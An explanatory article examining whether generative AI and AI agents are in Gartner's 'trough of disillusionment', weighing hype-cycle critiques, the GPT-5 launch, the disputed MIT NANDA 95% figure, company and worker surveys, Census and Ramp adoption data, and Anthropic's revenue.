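# Are Generative AI and AI Agents in a "Trough of Disillusionment"?

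## Gartner's hype cycle and where it places generative AI and AI agents

Generative AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is software that produces text, code, images or other content. An AI agent uses tools and takes actions to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human direction, and "agentic AI" is the general name for such systems. Much of the business debate about both uses terms from Gartner, an American research firm that advises companies on technology. Gartner holds that a new technology typically rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then, if it survives, slowly recovers. In 2025 it placed generative AI in the trough and AI agents at the peak.

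Many commentators took the placement as a sign that the AI boom was faltering. They also cited failed company projects, nervous investors and a badly received new model from OpenAI. Their opponents answered that use, revenue and capability were all still rising. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about the meaning of "trough", a word Gartner has defined in more than one way.

### The curve and its five phases

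David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency who objects to how cryptocurrency promoters use the hype cycle, traces the idea to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick had noticed that publicity for an innovation peaks well before the innovation is much use to an IT department. Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, adapted Fosdick's graph in 1995, and Gartner now publishes many hype cycles, each covering one field.

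Expectations run up the side of the chart. The horizontal axis, as Gartner explains it in *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese edition of its 2025 AI cycle, relates those expectations to the proven value of the innovation over time. A technology moves from left to right through five phases:

1. **Innovation trigger.** A breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking, often before anyone can buy a usable product.
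2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** Use grows, but there is more hype than proof. Some projects succeed and more fail.
3. **Trough of disillusionment.** The excitement wears off, and early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** Organisations work out by experiment where the technology helps, and suppliers bring out better versions.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** The benefits are plain to most buyers and the technology goes mainstream.

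Gartner's analysts place technologies on the hype cycle by judgment rather than by formula. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explain that the analysts agree among themselves on how much hype a technology attracts and how mature it is. Hype counts for more early on, when little is known about the technology, and evidence on performance and adoption matters more later. Gartner says that it informs these judgments with surveys and conversations with clients and suppliers.

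Linden and Fenn attribute the first part of the curve mainly to empty media hype and the second part mainly to better performance and growing adoption. The curve therefore tracks two different things, and a technology can enter the trough because discussion of it has turned negative, even while more people use it every month.

Adoption figures do not settle the matter either. Linden and Fenn put the start of the plateau at adoption by about 30% of a technology's target audience. By the time of Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024), the threshold was about 20%. That report estimated that computer vision and foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind generative AI, had each already reached 20% to 50% of their target audience. Yet it placed computer vision entering the plateau and foundation models still some way behind.

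A technology can also be at different positions in different uses. Linden and Fenn give the example of speech recognition, which in 2003 was on the slope in call centres and in the trough on desktop computers. This matters a good deal for interpreting what Gartner has said about AI in 2026.

### From the peak to the trough

Generative AI first appeared on Gartner's cycle for emerging technologies in 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). By summer 2023, the first after ChatGPT's release, it was at the top of the curve, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). In June 2024 Gartner judged that it had passed the peak, "although hype about it continues", and that in most cases it had yet to deliver the expected business value. The August 2024 cycle for emerging technologies also placed it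 past the peak. Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran explained in remarks published by Digitalisation World that companies had moved on from excitement about the models to looking for uses that would bring a financial return.

BigDATAwire (2025) reported that generative AI "now sits in the Trough of Disillusionment" in Gartner's 2025 hype cycle for AI. It connected the fall with stalled projects, messy company data and a shortage of people able to manage the systems. Gartner's chart did place generative AI in the trough, but its press release that August mentioned only a "gradual pivot" away from generative AI as the centre of attention. The release put AI agents at the peak, together with "AI-ready data", meaning data in a fit state for AI to use.

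### The 2026 statements

Gartner's statements since then are hard to reconcile. In January, Gartner (2026) quoted its analyst John-David Lovelock as saying that AI was in the trough "throughout 2026", without specifying which kind of AI. He said companies would therefore get AI mostly from their existing software suppliers, not through "moonshot" projects. CIO Dive, a trade publication, also quoted Lovelock as saying that expectations "won't get lower than they are this year".

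Gartner's 2026 hype cycle for generative AI alone, published in May, gives a different picture. Chi-gyu Hwang of Digital Today, citing The Register, reported that Gartner assessed 30 technologies and placed none on the plateau. But coding assistants, image and video generators and summarising tools were already on the slope of enlightenment, and more than half of their target markets had adopted them. That adoption exceeds Gartner's 20% threshold for the plateau, but the plateau also requires benefits that buyers accept as proven, and worries about intellectual property and inaccurate output persist. In July, Gartner said in *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) that generative AI assistants and applications would reach the plateau "soon".

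Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* still places agentic AI at the peak, since only 17% of organisations have deployed agents and more than 60% expect to within two years. Gartner calls this the most aggressive adoption curve of any emerging technology in its survey. It also says that most deployments are narrow and that fully autonomous agents are not ready for most company uses.

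Within one year, Gartner has put AI at its lowest point of expectation, agents at their highest, and coding assistants on the way back up. The rule about speech recognition explains some of this, since different applications can sit at different points. But the categories overlap. Gartner names software engineering as one of the main areas where companies are trying agents, and a coding tool that works through a task by itself is both a coding assistant and an agent, so it could be placed either on the slope or at the peak.

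On October 1, Gartner (2026) publicly summarised its 2026 AI cycle, the successor to the chart that started the argument. The summary gives no position for generative AI as a whole. According to Gartner, concern has moved from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and earn back their cost. One would expect that complaint in the trough, but people would be working on roughly the same problems if they had begun to climb out.

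### Forecasts of abandoned projects

In July 2024, Gartner (2024) also predicted that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept, a small trial to test whether an idea can work. It cited poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value. Gartner analyst Rita Sallam said executives had become impatient for returns, while their organisations were struggling to prove any. The more ambitious projects could cost $5 million to $20 million.

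That deadline passed almost a year ago. The closest thing to an assessment of the forecast came before then, in March 2025, when Gartner (2025) quoted Lovelock on "high failure rates" in first trials but gave no figure. Gartner does not assess the forecast in its public summaries of its 2026 cycles. The forecast would be hard to check anyway, because Gartner did not say what counted as a project or who would count them. A 30% abandonment rate is also not obviously bad, since the purpose of a proof of concept is to find out whether to continue. A company that never abandoned one would probably be testing only safe ideas or ignoring its test results. Judging whether 30% is unusually high would require knowing how often companies drop other kinds of software project at the same stage.

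Gartner's forecast for agents is bolder. It expects organisations to cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls, and it repeated this forecast in October 2026. If Gartner is right, the cancellations will look very much like a trough for agents. But the number of agents in use could still rise sharply if companies start enough new projects.

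Gartner also predicts that at least half of generative AI projects will overrun their budgets through 2028. This is weaker evidence of disillusionment, because a company may well keep paying for an over-budget project if it turns out to be worth it.

### How well the curve describes past technologies

All of this assumes that the hype cycle describes something real. The research on that question is thin and mostly unfriendly.

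Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, reviewed Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner way of burning coal), they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and internet searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach", and urged Gartner to base the curve on a mathematical model so that it could make its analyses quantitative. Three technologies is a small test, but the criticism of Gartner's method doesn't depend on it, because without a stated rule for placing a technology, nobody outside Gartner can show that a placement is wrong.

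Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and found "incongruences" with its reports. They thought the idea of hype was worth keeping, but not necessarily the cycle. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed two decades of the emerging-technologies chart in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well." In a passage that Gerard quotes, Mullany concludes that the median technology does not follow the cycle, but seems to because people remember the technologies that succeeded and recall their own predictions as better than they were.

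The clearest numbers come from The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), which extended Mullany's work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Cloud computing, by contrast, rose without a crash. About six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not come out.

The Economist based its six-in-ten figure on Gartner's placements, so any errors in them affect the figure too. A technology can also leave the chart without failing. When Gartner dropped three entries from its 2024 AI cycle, it folded one into a broader category, left another to a different chart and removed the last for "lack of hype". Some of the six in ten may have disappeared for similar reasons. Even so, the finding undermines the common and comforting belief that the trough is a stage on the way to success.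 Gerard argues that people cite the curve just when they have no evidence that their technology will recover.

If only a fifth of technologies follow the whole path, then a place in the trough is weak evidence of what happens next, for pessimists as well as optimists. The chart is especially hard to apply to AI because in 2003 Linden and Fenn listed both artificial intelligence and "intelligent agents" as "phoenix" technologies, which pass through enthusiasm and disappointment repeatedly.

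Gartner defends the cycle as a guide for buyers and says it should be judged as one. Linden and Fenn use it to warn against investing in a technology because it is fashionable and against ignoring one because it has gone out of fashion. Gartner tells clients on its page about the method to match the timing of a purchase to their appetite for risk. It also does not promise a recovery. In *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a Gartner analyst describes the trough as the place where "the hard work takes place" and says that some technologies never leave it.

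The advice to be patient and check costs is sensible, and a buyer could follow it without believing that most technologies trace the curve. But buying advice can't establish that a technology has stalled, which is the interpretation that made the 2025 placement newsworthy.

### GPT-5 and the mood of August 2025

The claim spread beyond Gartner's clients in August 2025, mainly because of GPT-5. OpenAI released the model on August 7, two days after Gartner's press release. GPT-5 therefore had no effect on Gartner's placement, but the public saw the two stories as one.

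Expectations for GPT-5 were very high more than two years after GPT-4, and OpenAI had helped to raise them. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcaster Theo Von that he had felt "useless" after GPT-5 answered a question he could not. On the eve of the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from Star Wars. At the launch he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate in any subject.

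Users got a better model in a clumsy product. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was several models behind a router, software that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons before it answers. OpenAI removed the menu of older models at the same time, with almost no warning. Many users were furious, especially those who missed GPT-4o's warmer manner. Some had built their work around the old models, and some had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion. Paying subscribers objected to tight limits on the reasoning model. People also shared examples of elementary mistakes, such as miscounted letters and maps with invented place names, and OpenAI's launch presentation contained bar charts whose bars did not match their numbers.

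The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had argued for years that making language models bigger would not produce general intelligence, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Critics like him saw GPT-5's errors as old problems that scaling had not fixed, and thought the industry had bet enormous sums on a method that was reaching its limits.

Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, raised the limits, restored a choice between fast and slow modes, and promised to make GPT-5 warmer. Altman explained that the router had broken for part of the first day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was. A week after the launch, he admitted at a dinner with reporters that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" parts of the release, but he conceded nothing about the model's ability. He also said that investors were overexcited about AI. In the same weeks, many people were quoting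 a report from MIT's NANDA project that most company pilots of generative AI showed no measurable return. Together, the GPT-5 launch, Altman's remark about investors, and the NANDA report gave "trough of disillusionment" its popular meaning.

The reply was that GPT-5 was about as good as past progress would have led one to expect. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It estimated about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released in April. This fit the trend, in which the length had been doubling every seven months or faster. The estimate was rough (METR's range ran from about one hour to four and a half), and software tasks are only part of what people want from AI, but it is better evidence than examples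 of miscounted letters. The improvement over GPT-4 was also large. It felt small because OpenAI had released several models in between, so users compared GPT-5 with those more recent models.

Both camps had a point, because they were answering different questions. GPT-5 fell short of what Altman had led people to expect, which is disillusionment in the ordinary sense. But it did not show that progress had stopped, and the far stronger models released since then make that claim very hard to defend. By late 2025, the Financial Times' *Generative AI’s rapid journey through the ‘hype cycle’* nevertheless used Gartner's curve to frame the whole story of generative AI since ChatGPT.

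### Three things "trough" can mean

Gartner's own definitions of the trough contain at least three separate claims.

A trough can mean **lower expectations**, which is what the hype cycle's vertical axis is supposed to show. In the 2024 AI cycle, Gartner defines the trough as the phase in which an innovation becomes unfashionable and media interest wanes. The relevant evidence includes what executives, workers and the public say, how their answers change over time, and how GPT-5 was received. A technology that works well can still be in this kind of trough if people expected too much of it.

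**Poor returns.** In the 2025 definition, early adopters report weak performance and a low return on their spending. Testing this requires measurements of output, cost and profit, preferably compared with what would have happened without AI. Complaints aren't enough evidence, since a firm may complain about a tool that saves it money or praise one that doesn't. Heavy use isn't enough either, because companies may keep buying a disappointing product for fear of falling behind.

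**Falling use or investment.** According to Gartner's general page about the method, producers fail in the trough, and investment continues only if the survivors improve their products enough to satisfy early adopters. Linden and Fenn likewise expected suppliers to fail or merge and their shares to sell cheaply. This is the reading of the trough that would alarm an investor, and it is the easiest to check because use and spending can be measured. It is also the least consistent with Gartner's own account of generative AI. In March 2025 Lovelock described falling expectations alongside billions in new investment by the companies that build the models, called the combination a "paradox", and predicted that it would last through 2026.

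## What companies, workers and the public say

### The 95% figure

In August 2025, people were quoting *The GenAI Divide* (July 2025), a NANDA report by Aditya Challapally, Chris Pease, Ramesh Raskar and Pradyumna Chari. It reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. NANDA began at the MIT Media Lab and develops infrastructure for AI agents. In the first half of 2025, the authors reviewed more than 300 public AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. Fortune, which made the report famous, described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, and dozens of other outlets repeated those larger numbers.

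The 95% most likely comes from a chart about "task-specific" AI tools, which a company builds or buys for one particular job. About 60% of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully put one into production. So about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The claim that 95% of pilots failed wrongly counts the 80% of organisations that never ran one. The paper makes the same mistake when it states that just 5% of pilots were "extracting millions in value".

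Even the 25% figure assumes that each group in the chart is a subset of the one before it. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complained that the study never explains how the groups relate. Goedecke (2025), in *Is it worrying that 95% of AI enterprise projects fail?*, got 8.3% by dividing by the 60 organisations that had evaluated a tool.

A tool counted as successful if users or executives had remarked on it as "causing a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". Wiblin (2026) points out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this test is demanding, because the effect had to appear within six months. A project that broke even, or was due to pay off the following year, was a failure by this test. The test is also loose in one way, because it relies on interviews rather than company accounts. A project that fell short had not necessarily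 produced "zero return".

The 5% also leaves out the most common way of using generative AI. About 40% of the organisations had deployed general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal chatbots for their jobs, often without the company having bought anything. The authors gave this little weight because such tools mainly help individuals and don't show up in profits. Wiblin replies that more productive staff should let a competent company sell more or hire less. That is plausible but not automatic, since workers may keep the saved time for themselves or spend it on things nobody needed. (Denominators are treacherous: the written summary of Wiblin's episode turns "staff at over 90% of companies" into over 90% of staff.)

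The sample is also small. Wiblin thinks the 5% rests on the 52 interviews alone, in which case it represents two or three companies. If about ten of the 52 ran pilots and three succeeded, the standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate of pilots runs from roughly 7% to 65%. This uncertainty is as much a problem for the critics' 25% as for the original claim. Wiblin calls 25% "very impressive" but also concedes, more convincingly, that the study is too weak to teach anyone much about AI.

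The four authors also had an interest in the answer, because they all worked on AI agents or the systems that connect them. They concluded that corporate AI was failing because it could not remember or learn from its users, recommended agent frameworks as the solution and named NANDA as one of the most promising. They may well be right about memory. But most people who cited "the MIT study" did not know that its authors were developing the technology it recommended, and at first readers could get the report only by filling in a form. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor whom Raynovich quotes, searched the report repeatedly for support for the 95% and called on NANDA to release the data or retract.

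MIT distanced itself from the report. Tod Machover, faculty director of the Media Lab, told a writer that it was "a preliminary, non-peer-reviewed piece" that individual researchers had posted briefly to invite feedback. The two authors at MIT did not answer the same writer's detailed questions about their method.

Goedecke also argues that the 95% failure rate, even if correct, would not show that AI is hype, because big IT projects usually fail. One study Goedecke cites put the failure rate of IT transformations at 84%, and another found 61% for IT projects in general and up to 98% for large, complex ones. The comparison makes a high failure rate look much less damning, but it is rough, because the second study judged projects by time, budget and customer satisfaction, and a project can succeed on all three without raising profits.

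### Larger surveys of companies

Larger surveys appear to conflict. In 2025 the research firm S&P Global Market Intelligence surveyed about 1,000 people at companies in North America and Europe and found that 42% of the companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. The same year, researchers at the Wharton business school and the consultancy GBK Collective surveyed about 800 senior decision-makers at large American companies. About three-quarters reported a positive return on generative AI.

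Nearly 2,000 people answered the consultancy McKinsey's 2025 *State of AI* survey, and about 39% attributed some of their company's operating profit to AI. About 6% worked at "high performers", which McKinsey defines as companies that attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. Blake (2026) reports in *Only 3% of Organizations Hit AI ROI Goals, Gartner Finds* that 80% of individuals in McKinsey's August 2026 survey reported productivity gains, and that the share of high performers was again 6%.

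The most negative figure comes from Gartner in October 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point*, reports that 3% of organisations had achieved their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains. Headlines exaggerated this finding. According to Kelly's own headline, only 3% of companies recorded any savings, while Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, writes that 3% reached their productivity and savings goals. A company that wanted to save $10 million and saved $6 million would be counted in the 97%, even if it was satisfied with the result.

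| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wharton, 2025 | A positive return on generative AI | about 75% |
| S&P Global, 2025 | Abandoning most AI initiatives before production | 42% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | Any effect of AI on operating profit | 39% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | At least 5% of operating profit from AI, and significant value | about 6% |
| Gartner, 2026, from Kelly | The cost savings they wanted, through productivity gains | 3% |

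Most of these results can be true together. A company could try 20 uses of AI, drop 12 and make a little money on the other eight, but much less than it had hoped. It would then have a positive return, but it would also have abandoned most of its initiatives and missed its savings target. The surveys differ mainly in how much a company must gain to count as a success, and the share of companies that qualify falls steeply as that threshold rises.

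Survey results also depend on who responds. Senior executives often approved the spending and want it to have worked, while technical staff see more of the failed trials. Some respondents can't know the return because they don't know the spending. In another Gartner survey, about 11% of organisations did not know what their own function had spent on AI in 2025. Kitson (2026), in *International report shows only a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully*, reports that the survey had 1,303 respondents and that only 22% of organisations had spread AI successfully across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach.

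Gartner and McKinsey, which ran the surveys, also sell advice, so they benefit if clients believe that AI pays off well for the few companies that manage it properly. Blake attributes the Gartner result to badly aligned leadership and unchanged ways of working, not to the technology, and describes McKinsey's high performers as the companies that redesigned their work. This explanation suits the consultancies and may still be right, but a survey of managers cannot easily distinguish a bad tool from a good one used badly.

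The S&P Global result is the most useful for judging whether there is a trough, because it compares two years. The jump in abandonment from 17% to 42% is large. Part of it could come from companies starting more speculative trials, but it also fits early adopters finding that their first ideas did not work. The Gartner result fits poor returns too, at least compared with what companies hoped for. Yet TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) reports that 85% of organisations plan to spend more on AI. TechSpot attributes this to "blind faith", but executives might be getting benefits other than cost savings, expecting the savings later, or worrying about competitors.

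### How many companies use agents

Estimates of agent use depend even more on definitions. Gartner reports that 17% of organisations have deployed agents, whereas more than 70% said they used them in a survey commissioned by Camunda, which sells software for coordinating business processes and agents. But only 11% of agent use cases in that survey had reached production.

The 70% is a share of organisations, including those still experimenting, while the 11% is a share of use cases. A bank with ten agent projects, one of them live, is a single "yes" in the first count and one success out of ten in the second. Gartner asked about deployment, which excludes many of the experimenters. McKinsey's 2025 survey shows the same gap within a single survey: 23% said their organisation was scaling up an agent system somewhere in the business, and a further 39% had begun experimenting. Either 23% or 62%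 could be reported accurately, depending on whether experiments are included.

There is also no agreement on what an agent is. Suppliers have good reason to call chatbots and older automation "agents", and a manager filling in a questionnaire will probably use the word the same way. Still, the surveys consistently show that trials far outnumber working systems, as one would expect near a peak of expectations. Companies could therefore still cancel a great many projects.

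### Companies that reversed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But it kept the assistant, and later that year said the software was doing the work of 853 agents.

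Commonwealth Bank of Australia's retreat was more embarrassing. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer calls. In August the bank apologised, conceded that the jobs were not redundant and let the workers stay. It still announced a partnership with OpenAI that same month.

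Gartner (2026) predicts that unless employers plan their workforces better, by 2029 they will rehire 30% of the workers they replaced with AI, often at higher cost. This forecast is not evidence that rehiring is already common, and it implies that employers will not rehire the other 70%.

Cases like these are good evidence that executives sometimes cut jobs before checking whether the software could do them. They don't show how often this happens, because a bank that apologises to 45 workers makes news around the world, while a company whose bot works tolerably well for two years gets no coverage. Collections of successes have the opposite bias. Raynovich's firm, Futuriom, keeps a database of more than 130 companies that report gains from AI, and Raynovich acknowledges that it favours successful projects. The database shows that some companies get a return, but not that most do.

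### Fear and disappointment in repeated polls

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel, so its polls can show whether the mood has changed. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that it has barely moved since, at 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52%. Only 9% are now more excited than concerned, half the share in 2021.

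The timing of public concern doesn't fit a trough. Concern jumped in ChatGPT's first year, when generative AI was climbing toward the top of Gartner's curve, and stayed level through the GPT-5 launch and the 95% headlines. If Americans had become disillusioned in 2025, one might expect their level of concern to have changed that year.

Public worry about AI also differs from disappointment with it. Park finds growing worry about job losses, with young adults in particular becoming more concerned. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes similar pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries. People who fear losing their jobs to AI generally believe that it works or soon will, while people who are disappointed believe it doesn't work well enough. A person can hold both views (a translator may think the output is bad and still expect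 clients to accept it), but commentators who call both a "backlash" are combining nearly opposite opinions about what the technology can do.

The same confusion affects surveys of workers. *47% of Workers Resist AI, Billions in Investments Fail* (Blake, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 11,838 workers in 40 countries, in which 47% of those expected to use AI were resisting it, mainly because they feared losing their jobs. Such resistance can ruin a company's project and make the technology look disappointing. A single survey can't show whether resistance is growing, but the polling firm Gallup has tracked use over time. It found that 21% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in 2023, and 40% did by mid-2025.

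The best data on disappointment itself comes from software developers, because they use AI heavily and the website Stack Overflow surveys them about it every year.

| Stack Overflow respondents | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| View them favourably | 72.0% | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| View them unfavourably | 6.4% | 20.4% | 21.5% |

The earlier figures are from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The 2026 figures are from Stack Overflow (2026) and, for use, Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026). The questions about use are not identical from year to year, and respondents choose whether to take part, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes. The mix of respondents may also have changed, as the self-employed share rose from about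 4% to over 10% in one year.

Even so, the drop in 2025 is too large to dismiss, because unfavourable views tripled while use rose by 17 points. This is the clearest case in these polls of expectations falling while a technology spreads, and it happened at about the time Gartner put generative AI in the trough. Opinion has since mostly stopped falling, but a recovery is much less clear. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) links greater use with "greater positive sentiment", but favourable views rose by only about two points and unfavourable ones rose by one. Daily users are more positive, at 71%, though people who dislike AI are presumably less likely to use it every day.

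Agents have also spread quickly among developers. In 2025, 31% of respondents used them, and in a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026, 59% did. That is far above Gartner's 17%, partly because developers can start using a coding agent in an afternoon, even if their employer hasn't deployed one.

Trust is harder to track because Stack Overflow changed the answers developers could choose from. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reported that the share of developers who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% in 2024 to about a third in 2025. Stack Overflow now announces a "huge increase", from 31% to 87%. But the 87% includes the 48% who trust AI when they can easily verify the output and the 16% who trust it for low-risk tasks only, and many of those people could have answered "no" to the old question without having changed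 their minds. Only 6.6% trust it for many tasks including important decisions. The way developers use AI is consistent with this caution. About two-thirds of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, and only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

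## What adoption, revenue and investment figures show

### Business use since 2023

The Census Bureau keeps the main official record of AI use by American companies, surveying about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. When it first asked about AI, in September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

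Large firms seemed to break the trend. In September 2025 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, pointed to a decline in AI use among companies with more than 250 employees, from that year's peak of 14% to 12%. In *‘Human skills’ are at a premium again*, Lichtenberg (2025) linked the decline to the 95% figure and wrote that many corporations appeared to be reassessing AI. The decline mattered more than most of that summer's gloomy headlines because it seemed to show companies giving up AI.

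The evidence was thin, though. Companies that large supply only about 440 of the roughly 20,000 responses to each survey, so part of a two-point fall could be chance, even in the six-survey average that Slok used. Use across all firms had also grown by 68% in the year to September, although *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that growth slowed in the spring.

The dip can't be tracked any further in the same series because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The question had covered AI used in "producing goods or services" and now covers AI used in "any of its business functions", a change that nearly doubled the rate at once. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that, under the new wording, use among large firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The 2025 dip, if it was real,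 therefore did not last.

Growth in AI use across all firms has sped up. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 17.3% for mid-November 2025, 19.5% for early May 2026 and 24.6% for early October. The share rose about two points in the first 24 weeks and five in the next 22, during the year that Gartner's Lovelock said AI would spend entirely in the trough. The newest figure, for the two weeks to November 1, is 25.0%. By then an executive order had forced another change of wording, and the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The result barely changed, so most respondents presumably understood the new wording.

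The survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI and 22% expected to be using it six months later. By July, almost exactly 22% were using it. Businesses as a group had not overestimated how fast they would adopt AI, though these figures don't measure whether they were satisfied with it.

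### Why estimates of adoption differ so much

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment to more than 50,000 American businesses. In October 2026, 56.8% of them paid for AI, according to Ramp data in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). That is more than twice the Census rate.

Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) explains that Ramp's customers are keener on technology than most businesses, and that Ramp records payments while the Census Bureau uses a questionnaire. It adds that true adoption is probably higher still, because payments miss free tools and employees' personal accounts. That is a fair point about Ramp's customers, but it doesn't follow that more than half of all American businesses pay for AI, although Ramp says so and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) repeats it.

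Firm size matters too. The Census Bureau counts a three-person bakery and a national supermarket chain as one firm each, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Allen compares its survey with two others, one of individual workers and one of executives. Together with Ramp's index, they give very different pictures of late 2025:

| What the estimate counts | Share |
|---|---|
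| Firms that used AI in any business function (Census) | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Ramp customers that pay for AI | 45% |
| Labour force at firms whose executives report using AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the spread is probably due mainly to differences in sampling and in the unit counted. But weighting by employees raises the Census figure only to 32%, far below 78%, so much of the gap must come from something else. Allen's other suggestions include question wording and pressure on senior leaders to report using AI.

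Ramp's index also raised concern when it was flat at 45% in November 2025. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* asked whether the bubble was popping and answered, "I'm not calling it yet". Adoption then passed 50% in March 2026. Ramp changed its method in June 2026, so the size of the rise since then is uncertain, but Census data also show a rise.

These counts give a firm with one ChatGPT subscription the same weight as a firm that uses Claude throughout its operations. According to Kharazian's figures, the median business on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the median among the top 1% of spenders is $10,200. That top 1% accounts for 80% of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. AI is now common in business, but heavy use is still mostly limited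 to software companies and similar firms.

There is little sign of agents working around the clock, either. If AI use were spread evenly through the week, Sunday would account for about 14% of it. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of Ramp customers' AI use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work. That seems right, but the weekly pattern isn't evidence that agents are rare, since an engineer who gives an agent a four-hour task on Tuesday morning also adds to weekday use.

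### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue growth is the best single argument against a trough, because customers who had given up on generative AI would not have increased their spending so much. The company's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*).

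Anthropic's revenue, however, rose by over 140% between the first and second quarters, from $4.73 billion to more than $11.5 billion (Fortune, 2026), and quarterly growth has since slowed to just under 50%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company also went from an operating profit back to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

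The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge related to Anthropic's financing. Its spending commitments are more worrying. According to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years to bring in the full amount as revenue, and slightly more than a year to bring in the $70 billion. To meet these commitments, it has to keep growing fast or keep finding investors.

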